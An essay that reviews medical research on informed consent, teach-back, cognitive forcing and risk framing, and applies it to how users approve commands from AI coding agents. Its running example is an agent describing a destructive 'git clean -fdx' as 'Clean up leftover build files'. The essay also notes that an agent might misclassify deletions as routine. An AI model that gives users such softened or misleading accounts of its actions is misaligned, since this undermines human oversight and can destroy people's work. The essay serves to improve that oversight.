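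The five-page short form may still have been too long. Even among people who had read at least half of it, 38% said it contained more information than necessary. Trust may also have made people less inclined to read, since nearly everyone considered the researchers trustworthy and the study involved little physical risk. A user who has watched an agent complete a hundred tasks safely may feel similar trust. But length is unlikely to be why a user ignores a one-line explanation, which takes only a few seconds to read.

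### Summaries at the front of the form

US regulators responded to long consent forms by requiring a summary before the full form. The requirement is in the revised Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human participants, and applies to trials begun since January 2019. Consent forms must open with a "concise and focused" presentation of the key information, which should help people understand why they might or might not want to take part.

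*Qualitative assessment of proposed visual key information pages for informed consent* (Cooksey, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that the federal Office for Human Research Protections recommends covering the study's purpose, duration, procedures, risks and benefits in this summary, along with alternative treatments, costs and payments, and the right to refuse or leave. But *Characterization of key information sections in informed consent forms posted on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the Common Rule itself does not fix the summary's content or format.

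In March 2024 the FDA issued draft recommendations, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*, which its website still marked "Not for implementation" in February 2026. According to Emanuel and colleagues, the accompanying template is two pages long and requires an eighth-grade reading level. The FDA meant it as an addition to the full consent form, but Emanuel and colleagues simplified it for their short form and tested that as a replacement. The short form's middling score is therefore not evidence that such summaries fail when added to the full form.

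The hardest part of writing a summary is deciding which risks to include. Cooksey and colleagues interviewed 40 people, including researchers, members of ethics boards and community representatives. Some wanted every risk listed, while others wanted only the main ones. One member of a research team suggested telling patients that, out of 75 listed risks, they might really experience nausea or vomiting.

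With that approach, people learn what will probably happen but may not learn about a rare and much worse outcome. The line "Clean up leftover build files" has the same weakness.

People who run studies also find summaries hard to write. In *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Toolkit for Creating Visual Key Information*, Goldstein, Troubh and colleagues (2025) asked 15 researchers and research staff to spend about 20 minutes filling in a one-page template from a full consent form. Eight had difficulty condensing the content, and eight said they couldn't fit what they wanted into the boxes. The model behind Claude Code has to write a similar summary for each command, in no more than ten words.

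### Details behind a click

An approval prompt could show a short line and put the list of affected files behind a "show details" button, but this works only if enough people press it. Emanuel and colleagues write that participants "routinely ignore" a standard consent form when it comes with a short summary. If that were generally true, the button would be nearly useless.

The apparent source of their statement is much narrower. *Concise Consent Forms Appreciated—Still Not Comprehended* (Perrault and McCullock, 2019) used a 71-word consent text for an online study, not a summary attached to a medical consent form. People could either continue or read more about the study and its ethical approval, and all 429 participants continued without reading more.

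The study was about preventing sexually transmitted diseases and carried minimal risk, so participants may have had little reason to want more detail. Perrault warned in an interview with Evans (2019), *Is 'Informed Consent' an Oxymoron?*, that the study's conclusions don't extend to all kinds of research.

Even so, on average they understood only about half of the content of the 71 words. 98% couldn't recall how to contact the university's ethics board, which hardly matters. It is more worrying that 83% couldn't recall the risks and about a third didn't know how long the study would take. Perrault and McCullock didn't measure whether people had read the text, but in an earlier study of forms with 150 to 190 words, Perrault found that 21% of participants hadn't read the form and 69% had only skimmed it.

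*Informing Potential Participants about Research* (Kirkby, Calvert and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence from recruitment for a real study of blood pressure monitoring. The researchers gave 44 of the people they invited an online information sheet that recorded what they opened. It listed common questions, each with up to three levels of answer. The first level was brief, the second matched the standard paper sheet, and the third gave more detail.

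Of the 44 people, 18 opened nothing and another 18 never went past the first level. Only eight reached the detail of the standard sheet for any question. The median time spent on the information was 57 seconds. Kirkby and colleagues also had an unplanned group of 106 people who answered the invitation email without opening any information, and 63 of them booked an appointment. They had not yet consented, because a nurse would first explain the study at the appointment.

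People were selective about what they opened. Half looked at the risks long enough to read the first level, and half did so for expenses, but only 14% did so for what would happen if they withdrew. This gives some hope that users would open a list of files if its label made a risk obvious, but the sample is very small and measuring blood pressure is not frightening.

Kirkby and colleagues also tested understanding, and people who had opened nothing scored 11 out of 15 on average, the same as people who had received the online sheet. Those who had opened nothing did well even on confidentiality and ethical review, which suggests that they answered from general knowledge. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a text informed anyone, unless the researchers also test people who haven't seen it. The same applies to agents, since a programmer who already knows `git clean` would pass a test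 on the command whatever the one-line explanation said.

A larger experiment tested the effect of putting details behind links. *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* (Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues, 2024) involved 2,437 Swedish adults who wanted help to drink less. Half saw all the information about a trial on one page, while the others had to click links to read how the researchers would handle their personal data and publish the results. About 90% of each group consented.

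Two months later, 40% of participants given links said they didn't recall reading anything about personal data, compared with 30% of those who had seen everything on one page. Only about half of the participants answered these questions, and the researchers had no record of who had clicked the links. The difference still suggests that the links caused some people to miss information. One participant in the group with links said, "I did not read, I just wanted to get started." A developer waiting for an agent to finish a task may feel the same way.

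These studies suggest that most people won't look for extra detail when the risk seems low, though they don't show that everyone ignores it. A prompt for an action that could destroy someone's work should therefore include that warning in the text users see first, with only supporting detail, such as file names, behind the button.

### Feeling informed

In the 2026 trial of three forms, average test scores differed by almost 14 percentage points between the long and medium forms. The shares of people who felt well informed differed by only three points, a difference that could be due to chance. People can reasonably feel well informed after getting two thirds of the questions right, but a sponsor who had asked them only how they felt would have had no reason to replace the long form.

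START shows a similar problem. In each group, 98.9% of participants were very or somewhat satisfied with how they had learned about the trial. But almost one in five didn't know that chance would determine when they began treatment.

Bertoli and colleagues studied 105 Argentine patients and found that 51.4% rated their own knowledge of a trial as high, while only 14.3% scored high on the test. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include the study in their review. If the researchers had set a lower threshold for a high score, the patients would have looked less overconfident.

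In the Japanese trial, people's ratings of how well they understood an issue did not correlate with whether they remembered it correctly. If the same is true of approval prompts, a user's doubts are not a good signal to stop and check.

*Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) found a modest relationship between how well people thought they understood a medical procedure and how well they scored on questions about it. In the study, 275 Romanian adults read an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and answered eight questions. Scores were high, averaging 6.81, and people rated their understanding at an average of 4.22 out of 5. The correlation between scores and ratings was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who felt surer tended to score higher, but there were many exceptions. How well people thought they knew medical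 terms had no significant relationship with their scores.

Tănase and colleagues also asked whether participants would sign the form. Those who said yes, no or "it depends" had similar comprehension scores, so willingness to sign was a poor guide to how well someone had understood it. The procedure was imaginary, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, so the result may not hold for real patients. If the result also applies to AI agents, a user's click on "Yes" would be weak evidence that they had understood the explanation.

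### From 1,376 words to fifteen

Consent forms are far longer than the explanations in approval prompts. The short form in the 2026 trial had 1,376 words, about ninety times as many as a 15-word explanation. The 71-word consent text is the closest comparison, but it is almost five times as long as that explanation and came from a survey with little at stake.

Some of the differences favour the single line. A patient has to find the important facts among dozens of others and remember them for the test, while a user can look at the line while deciding and doesn't have to search through its 15 words. In an Italian study reviewed by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, patients could consult the consent form as they answered, and correct answers about the benefits ranged from roughly 35% to 97%, depending on whether people found the relevant passage.

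The main disadvantage of a one-line explanation is how much it must leave out. The three-page form conveyed randomisation and the most common risk nearly as well as the 14-page form, but did worse on other questions. A line of 15 words has room for perhaps two facts, so a user could understand both and still not learn a third that would have changed the decision.

None of these trials compared a single sentence with a full page, so they can't show how much people would still understand after such a large cut. They also measured understanding only after people had agreed or finished reading, when a wrong answer no longer affected the decision. A clinic can instead ask patients to explain the plan in their own words, and correct any misunderstanding before they sign.

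## Trials that make people explain or answer before they agree

Shortening the consent form made no difference to understanding in START, but rewriting it helped in the 2026 trial of three lengths. Other researchers have changed what people do before they sign, for example by having them answer questions or explain the study in their own words. If these steps matter more than the text, asking an agent's user a question about a command might help more than describing the command better.

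Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomised trials, published up to September 2010, of 54 ways to improve consent. Where they could, they pooled the results as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average test scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread.

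| What the researchers changed | Clearly improved understanding | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Multimedia, such as videos | 5 of 16 | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) |
| Enhanced forms | 9 of 22 | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) |
| Extended discussion | 3 of 6 | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) |
| Test and feedback | 1 of 3 | Not pooled |
| Other | 2 of 7 | Not pooled |

The effect of 1.73 that makes enhanced forms appear clearly the best option is implausibly large. If scores followed a bell curve, it would mean that the average reader of an enhanced form outscored about 96% of people who read the ordinary one. Yet three of the nine successful forms raised scores by only four or five percentage points. The pooled effect was much smaller in the three trials where people were deciding whether to join a real study (0.57) than in the eight where they imagined one (2.23), and the result for real studies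 was compatible with no effect.

Extended discussion succeeded more often, but it was tried only six times. Among 230 cancer patients, those who also received a phone call from a nurse scored 83%, compared with 66% for the others. People with HIV benefited much less from an extra conversation with the enrolling doctor, scoring 63% with it and 60% without. The size of the overall benefit is uncertain because the review's abstract gives a pooled effect of 0.53 and its results section gives 1.03.

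Test and feedback means asking people questions and correcting their answers. In the one successful trial, older volunteers who got anything wrong repeated the quiz, up to three times. They averaged 89%, against 69% in the comparison group, but people who take the same quiz three times may just learn its answers. In the other two comparisons, staff asked psychiatric patients questions while explaining a study, then told them the correct answers. Scores were 10 or 11 points higher than without the questions, but the comparisons included only 24 and 32 people, so the differences could be due to chance.

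### A teach-back exchange

In teach-back, a clinician explains something, asks the patient to repeat it in their own words, and corrects any mistakes. Seely, Higgs and Nigh recommend that the clinician first say something like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that patients don't feel they are being tested (*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, 2022).

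Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, tested a scripted version in a role-play about gallbladder removal. Medical students played the surgeons, and 34 volunteers played the patients. The exchange went as follows:

1. The surgeon explains the risks, benefits and alternatives.
2. The surgeon asks the patient to state them in their own words, as a check on the explanation.
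3. The surgeon listens, then corrects specific mistakes and expands on the key points.
4. The patient explains everything again.
5. The surgeon clears up any remaining misunderstandings, and only then asks for consent.

The comparison group heard the same explanation, but the surgeon then only invited questions. Inviting questions relies on patients noticing what they have misunderstood, which they often don't. The review by Seely and colleagues cites a study in which most patients misunderstood some part of their discharge instructions, and most of those patients were unaware of it.

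On a quiz of ten true-or-false statements, the teach-back group averaged 8.35 and the comparison group 7.38. Guessing would score about 5, so a gain of one point is worthwhile, but it was barely statistically significant. The researchers had told everyone to say yes when the surgeon asked for consent, so the trial can't show whether better understanding would have changed anyone's decision.

The gain was smaller among real surgical patients. The same review describes a 2010 trial by Fink and colleagues in which patients used a web-based consent tool before one of four operations, such as a hip replacement. For one of the two groups, the tool also prompted the clinician to check the patient's understanding before the patient signed. That group scored 71.4% on a test of about 25 questions, compared with 68.2% for the other group, a difference of less than one correct answer.

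Clinicians also use teach-back less than they think. In a 2019 study that the review cites, trainee doctors believed they used it in 60% of conversations but did so in 2.5%. After training, they used it in 53%. An agent's software, by contrast, could display its question every time.

### Quizzes on a screen

*Interactive Informed Consent* (Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues, 2013) compared a paper consent form with an interactive iPad version. The iPad showed an introductory video, then the same form, then seven multiple-choice questions. After a wrong answer, it returned people to the relevant part of the form, and it allowed up to three attempts per question.

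Among the 55 patients who took a test the next day, the iPad group got 75% right and the paper group 58%. The two groups did not differ significantly in how understandable they had found the consent form, so patients' sense of how well they understood it gave little indication of the gap in scores.

Five of the 12 test questions had already appeared in the iPad quiz. On these, the iPad group scored 22 points higher than the paper group (85.4% against 63.4%). On the seven new questions, it scored 13.5 points higher (67.6% against 54.1%). The new questions are better evidence of understanding because people couldn't answer them by remembering the quiz. Some of the gain may have come from the video, however, because everyone who saw the video also took the quiz.

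*Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (Cohen, Byrom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 studies of electronic consent with 13,281 participants. Ten compared electronic and paper consent using established tests of comprehension. In six, people understood at least some points significantly better with the electronic version. The other four found no significant difference, and none favoured paper.

That is a generous definition of success, since a study that tests many points has many chances to find one improvement. Employees of the drug company AstraZeneca and of Signant Health, which supplies software for clinical trials, helped write the review. It also covers very different products, including videos, apps and ordinary forms on a screen. In one study, people understood a highly interactive version better than less interactive ones. In another, links to further information about key terms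 made no significant difference. These results are consistent with the idea that people learn more when they have to do something than when it is optional, but the evidence is limited.

### Recalling a correction and understanding it later

People can pass a test by repeating what someone has just told them. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* (Parikh, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2025) studied 120 patients who were about to leave hospital. Doctors asked them to explain their diagnosis, treatment, medication changes and follow-up plans, and scored each answer from 0 to 2. The doctors then gave each patient a one-page summary, talked it through and asked the patient to explain it back (teach-back). About 10 to 15 minutes later, the average score for medication changes had risen from 1.18 to 1.72, and the other three scores also rose.

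The study had no comparison group, and the doctors who gave the explanations usually scored the answers themselves. It shows that patients could repeat the main points soon after hearing them, but it doesn't show that they could still do so at home.

Evidence about later understanding is mixed. In a 2016 trial by Kesänen and colleagues, described in a review by Seely and colleagues, patients awaiting spinal surgery took a 27-question test, received corrections and then discussed the results with a nurse by phone. They still knew more than the comparison group six months after the operation, though the extra phone call may have helped as much as the test. In a study of heart-failure patients, the benefit of teach-back shrank after they left hospital. Nishimura and colleagues found that test and feedback had a lasting benefit in one trial but no significant one in another.

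How long a user needs to understand a command depends on what they are approving. To refuse a single `git clean -fdx`, they only need to understand the consequence for a few seconds. If they choose "yes, and stop asking about commands of this kind", they are also deciding about future commands in other folders, so they need to understand the command well enough to predict its effect in a new situation, not just answer correctly about the current folder.

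### Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt a quick decision so that people think it through. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photographed meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

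In one forcing design, people made their own choice first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion immediately, and with no AI at all. The results for meals where the AI was wrong were:

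| | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI on what to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Made the best replacement overall | 3% | 9% | 18% |

With cognitive forcing, people followed wrong AI advice less often on the first choice, but they still did much better on these meals without AI. For the complete decision, the share who followed the wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

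Across all meals, forcing didn't improve accuracy, apparently because people also rejected more good advice. Judging by the published averages, when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also note that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. If the same happened at an approval prompt, people would approve fewer unsafe actions but also somewhat fewer legitimate ones.

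The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people commit to an answer first works better than making them wait. A delay is easier to build, but users can look at another window while they wait.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and preference were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. However, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chose its approval prompt by user ratings might therefore reject the one that helps users catch the most errors.

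Forcing helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI's first choice was wrong, forcing reduced how often the upper half followed it from 77% to 57%. The lower half's drop, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. Both groups became better at finding the right ingredient, but only the upper half made significantly more correct decisions overall. The upper half also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

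### Later tests of cognitive forcing

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on reliance on AI advice, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence, but individual results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

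*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an agent's approval prompt. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's step-by-step plans for writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the fourth just clicked "Proceed".

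The assumptions question produced the lowest overreliance rate, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that it reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference was significant only against the "what if" question, not against the plain button. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the button group. Participants considered the "what if" question more helpful.

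The groups also ended up different sizes, even though the researchers assigned people to the four groups in rotation. Only 45 people finished in the group with the assumptions question, compared with 60 in the group with the button. If the less patient people dropped out, those who remained may have been unusually careful.

The results may have been weak because neither question had a right or wrong answer. Participants had to think about the plan, but nobody told them when they had misunderstood it. In teach-back and the iPad quiz, people learned of their mistakes and could correct them. The experiments didn't compare questions with and without correction, so this remains a hypothesis.

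### Sixty prompts or two

If a coding session produces 60 approval prompts, a 30-second check on each would take half an hour, while checking only two would take one minute. Thirty seconds is a reasonable estimate for a single question because people spent an average of 235 seconds on the iPad's seven questions, or about 34 seconds each. Teach-back took longer, adding 147 seconds to each conversation in the gallbladder role-play. At that rate, checking 60 prompts would take almost two and a half hours, and checking two would take about five minutes.

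Clinics also face pressure to save time. Electronic consent took longer than paper in seven of the ten comparisons that Cohen and colleagues reviewed. A trial at a German university hospital, *Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery* (2026), used videos mainly to reduce the time doctors spend on consent and measured patients' understanding as a secondary outcome.

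The half hour is worthwhile only if the checks prevent enough harm. In the earlier example, one prompt in 100 would destroy three hours of work, an average loss of 108 seconds per prompt. In the meal experiment, forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice by a quarter, from 64% to 48%. If a 30-second check prevented a quarter of the losses, it would save an average of 27 seconds per prompt, slightly less than the time it takes. But if the software required the check only where one prompt in ten was harmful, each check would save an average of 270 seconds. Less frequent checks should also limit habituation.

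Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some support for selective checks. In its experiments, making people consider the AI's advice closely when their trust was high improved their reliance on the AI and their accuracy.

For an agent, the obvious candidates for a required question are permanent deletions, payments, publishing, messages to outsiders, and rules that switch off future prompts. The software should identify these actions from the command and its likely effects, because an agent that describes a deletion as a cleanup might also classify it as routine. A fixed list will still miss some harm. It would flag the email to the auditor in the invoice example, but a question about the recipient wouldn't reveal that the attached file contained forbidden data.

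Experienced users shouldn't be exempt from explaining or answering before they agree. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, so experience helped but was far from enough.

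The correct answer to the question also needs to come from a source other than the agent's explanation. Before `git clean -fdx`, the software could run the version that only lists the files, then ask the user which of three files would still exist afterwards. After a wrong answer, it would show the list and ask again. This could help both users who hadn't read the prompt and those who had misunderstood it. But if the software took the correct answer from the agent's explanation, "Clean up leftover build files", it would mark users wrong for expecting the password file to be deleted, which would reinforce the misleading explanation.

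Open questions are harder to score. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), researchers asked users after each task to "explain what the agent did and why". They counted the parts of each answer that mentioned a step, a reason for a change, a formula, an error or a specific cell. This method rewards detail, so a long, confident explanation could score well even if it were wrong. Scoring teach-back at an approval prompt would require checking each statement against what the command will do.

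For work too large to cover with one question, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes selective, project-level checks. Independent auditors would choose pieces of AI-assisted research, and the staff responsible would have to show, without help from AI, that they understood them. If the staff failed, the auditors could hold up the affected work, and the staff could appeal. According to the paper, the prospect of an audit should encourage staff to understand more of their work, including the parts that auditors never examine.

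## How the wording of a risk changes what people take from it

Few approval prompts will test users' understanding, so users will usually have only the wording of one line to go by. Two true lines about the same risk can leave people with different beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have described the same risk to different groups as a ratio, a word, a count or a picture.

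### "Doubled" and "one more in 7,000"

In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer, third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot compared with older pills. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that the risk rose from one in 7,000 women on the previous generation of pill to two in 7,000 on the newer one.

The relative risk is the newer pill's rate divided by the older pill's. Going from 1 to 2 in 7,000 women means the risk doubled, or rose by 100%. The absolute increase is the difference between the two rates, which is one more woman in 7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points. Both are correct, but the relative risk leaves out the starting risk. If 700 in 7,000 women had developed clots on the older pill and 1,400 on the newer one, the risk would also have doubled, with 700 extra cases instead of one. Someone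 told only that the risk doubled can't tell which situation they are in.

The warning received heavy press coverage, and many women stopped taking the pill. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, compared conceptions just before and after the announcement and estimated that over the next five months conceptions rose by about 7% and abortions by about 9%. Most of the effect was among poorer women under 25. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales over the following year, while Laurance (1997), in *Health: Abortions leapt after Pill scare*, reported 10,000.

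The warning about third-generation pills seems to have been broadly true. The medical review *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* reports that further studies confirmed the higher risk, and another, *Combined Oral Contraceptives and the Risk of Thrombosis*, still places these pills among those with the highest risk. Del Bono and colleagues, however, write that later evidence disproved the studies behind the warning.

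Gigerenzer believes that absolute figures would have prevented the panic. Nobody can test this on the events of 1995, because no comparable group of women received only the absolute figures. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that the number of women with a prescription for the pill barely changed, and that the main effect was a switch from newer pills to older ones. Some of the pregnancies may have come from women switching incorrectly, and a calmer warning might not have prevented those.

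*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with BBC News that compared two wordings of a risk in a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. For about a day in March 2019, some readers saw that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the risk by 50%. Others saw that the risk was 9 in 100 for people who ate that much and 19 in 100 for people who ate less than one portion. The analysis covered 1,093 readers who then completed a survey.

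Of the readers who saw only "50%" and had to estimate the absolute risks, 97% got them wrong, with a median error of 11 percentage points on the higher risk. Readers who had seen the absolute figures typically remembered them exactly. The errors are unsurprising, since the "50%" readers never saw those figures, but both groups rated the story equally easy to understand. The "50%" readers gave lower ratings only if they had to estimate the absolute risks first. People similarly lower their ratings of how well they understand a zipper after trying to explain how it works. The participants had chosen to take part and were older and better educated than the public, so the wider readership may have made larger errors.

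Relative figures also change what people say they would do. In a 1993 study by Malenka and colleagues, cited by Farmer and colleagues, 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, but only 15% did when they read its absolute benefit. In a 2011 trial by Perneger and Agoritsas, 94% of doctors considered a drug effective after reading the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% after reading the absolute reduction. Patients in that trial responded almost the same way as the doctors, so medical training did little to reduce the effect of the wording.

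*How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects on Patient Choice Be Evaluated?* describes a randomised pilot with 770 people who considered taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Among those who saw the relative reduction in risk, 86% said they would start, compared with between 60% and 69% in the five groups who saw the benefit in other forms. About half of all participants said they preferred the relative figure.

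An agent could produce the same contrast without writing anything false. In a folder of 4,000 files, "Deletes 0.1% of the files here" and "Deletes 4 files" can describe the same command. If those four files are everything the developer wrote today, the percentage is more misleading because it makes a serious loss sound small, whereas the ratio in the pill example made a small change sound large.

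### What people hear in "common" and "rare"

Describing a risk with a word instead of a number can lead people to overestimate it. In 1998 the European Commission recommended five words for the frequency of side effects in medicine leaflets, each with an official range. In four studies, Berry, Knapp and Raynor asked more than 750 people to estimate risks from these words or from numbers. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) reports "gross overestimation of risk" from the words and recommends keeping them out of leaflets until researchers know how patients interpret them.

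Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, review a later trial with 120 patients taking statins. Officially, a "common" side effect occurs in 1% to 10% of people, but patients who read that word estimated 34.2% on average, while those who read a number instead estimated 8.1%. "Rare" officially means between 0.01% and 0.1%, but patients who read the word estimated 18.0% on average, which is 180 times the official maximum, and those who read a number estimated 2.1%.

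Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (*Words or numbers?*, 2014) combined ten randomised trials of verbal labels for side-effect risk, such as "common". Webster, Weinman and Rubin (*How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence … expectations?*, 2017) surveyed 1,003 adults in England about the current leaflet style, which gives both the word and the range, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)".

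| Label | Official range | Average estimate with the word, compared with a number (Büchter and colleagues) | Adults who thought the effect likely to happen to them, given word and range (Webster and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 points higher | 52% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 35 points higher | 45% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11 points higher | 8% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10 points higher | 6% |
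| Very rare | Under 0.01% | Not pooled | 4% |

This probably happens because regulators use the words on their own scale. Readers who don't know that scale rely on everyday speech, where "common" means happening often. Better words may not exist, since in a general practice study cited by Büchter and colleagues, even the lowest average estimates, for "rarely" and "almost never", were 7.5% and 9.9%.

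Adding a number to a word like "common" doesn't fully correct people's overestimates of a risk. Webster and colleagues found that almost half of adults expected a "common" side effect even though they were told that it affected at most one person in ten. Their survey had no group that saw the range alone. But Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people that compared the number alone with the word and number together, for side effects of the cancer drug paclitaxel. Estimates were higher for every side effect when the word was included, and four of the differences were statistically significant.

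Numbers only partly solve the problem. In the trials that reported it, between 9% and 50% of people who read a number gave the correct probability when asked moments later. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, mostly with imaginary prescriptions, so the results may not apply to other countries or to patients making real decisions. But the direction of the results was very consistent, and people were also more satisfied with numbers.

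Sue Blalock, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told the university that describing a medicine's side effects without numbers conveys the gist that it can cause harm and makes patients less willing to take it, while describing its benefits without numbers makes them more willing. An AI agent's one-line explanation usually describes a benefit. "Clean up leftover build files," for example, promises a tidier folder. If Blalock's finding carries over, that explanation will make users too willing to approve the command, and a general warning such as "This may be dangerous" will make them too reluctant, whether or not the command is harmful.

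### Survival and death

A writer who states a risk as a number can count the people who live or the people who die. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery was riskier in the short term but offered better long-term survival. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the probability of living instead of the probability of dying.

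*Puzzle*, a teaching exercise about this choice, reports that 84% of doctors chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survived the first month after it, compared with 50% when they read that 10% died in that month.

Positive wording doesn't always make a treatment more attractive. In the trial by Perneger and Agoritsas, 68% of doctors considered a drug effective when they read that it reduced deaths, but only 52% did when they read that it increased survival by the same amount. Mentioning death made surgery less attractive because surgery caused the deaths, and made the drug more attractive because the drug prevented them. Farmer and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people treat the choice of wording as a hint. If a doctor chooses to mention deaths from an operation, a patient may reasonably suspect that the doctor advises against it.

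In their review *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found that framing a probability as a gain or a loss changes how people perceive it and feel about it. They found far weaker evidence that such framing changes health behaviour, or even intentions.

*Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in attitudes or intentions between messages about gains and messages about losses. Loss messages did lead more people to get checked for breast and cervical cancer, but the effect faded with time. This is a weak test of the 1982 result because 90% survival and 10% mortality are the same fact, while gain and loss messages usually present two different facts, the benefits of attending a check and the dangers of missing it.

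Wording can affect how people feel physically. Yang and colleagues describe a double-blind trial in which everyone took a placebo. Among those who had read the usual warning about how many people get side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who had read a positive version about how many people don't.

A single word may be enough to change a choice. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, a 2026 experiment, US adults read messages about an identical knee scan, and those whose message called the finding "damage" were more likely to want invasive treatment than those who read "degenerative" or a neutral description. "Clean up" and "delete" may differ similarly, although nobody in these studies was approving a command. One remedy is to state both outcomes, as in "Deletes 3 of your 1,000 files and keeps 997",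 so that the writer's choice between them matters less.

### Percentages, counts and pictures

Percentages become hard to use when a reader has to combine several of them. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are destructive. The software shows a warning on 90% of the destructive commands and, by mistake, on 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 8% of the commands with warnings are destructive, but a user who sees a warning might assume that the command is probably destructive.

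In an example set of 1,000 commands, 10 are destructive. A warning appears on 9 of these and on 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so 9 of the 108 warnings are correct, or one in 12. Counts like these, which all come from the same starting group, are called natural frequencies. They help because they already include how rare destructive commands are, so the reader only has to compare 9 with 99.

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students on four Bayesian reasoning problems. On average, 7% of their answers were correct when the problems used probabilities and 45% when they used natural frequencies, so more than half were still wrong even with the better wording. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a preregistered trial from 2025, supports natural frequencies for explaining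 a single test result but found that odds worked better for several tests in a row.

For simpler comparisons, the best format depends on what the reader has to do. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which people compared two probabilities. They considered most of the evidence weak, but there was stronger evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates with a denominator such as 100 or 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X" figures, and that adding a picture to the numbers makes the calculation easier still. But in a large study by Woloshin and Schwartz, people answered questions about differences better when a table gave percentages than when it gave rates.

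Risks written as "1 in X" can be confusing because a bigger X means a smaller risk. The clot risks from 1995 would be "1 in 7,000" and "1 in 3,500", and a hurried reader could easily think the first is larger. If they are written as "1 in 7,000" and "2 in 7,000", only the first number changes, and a bigger number means a bigger risk.

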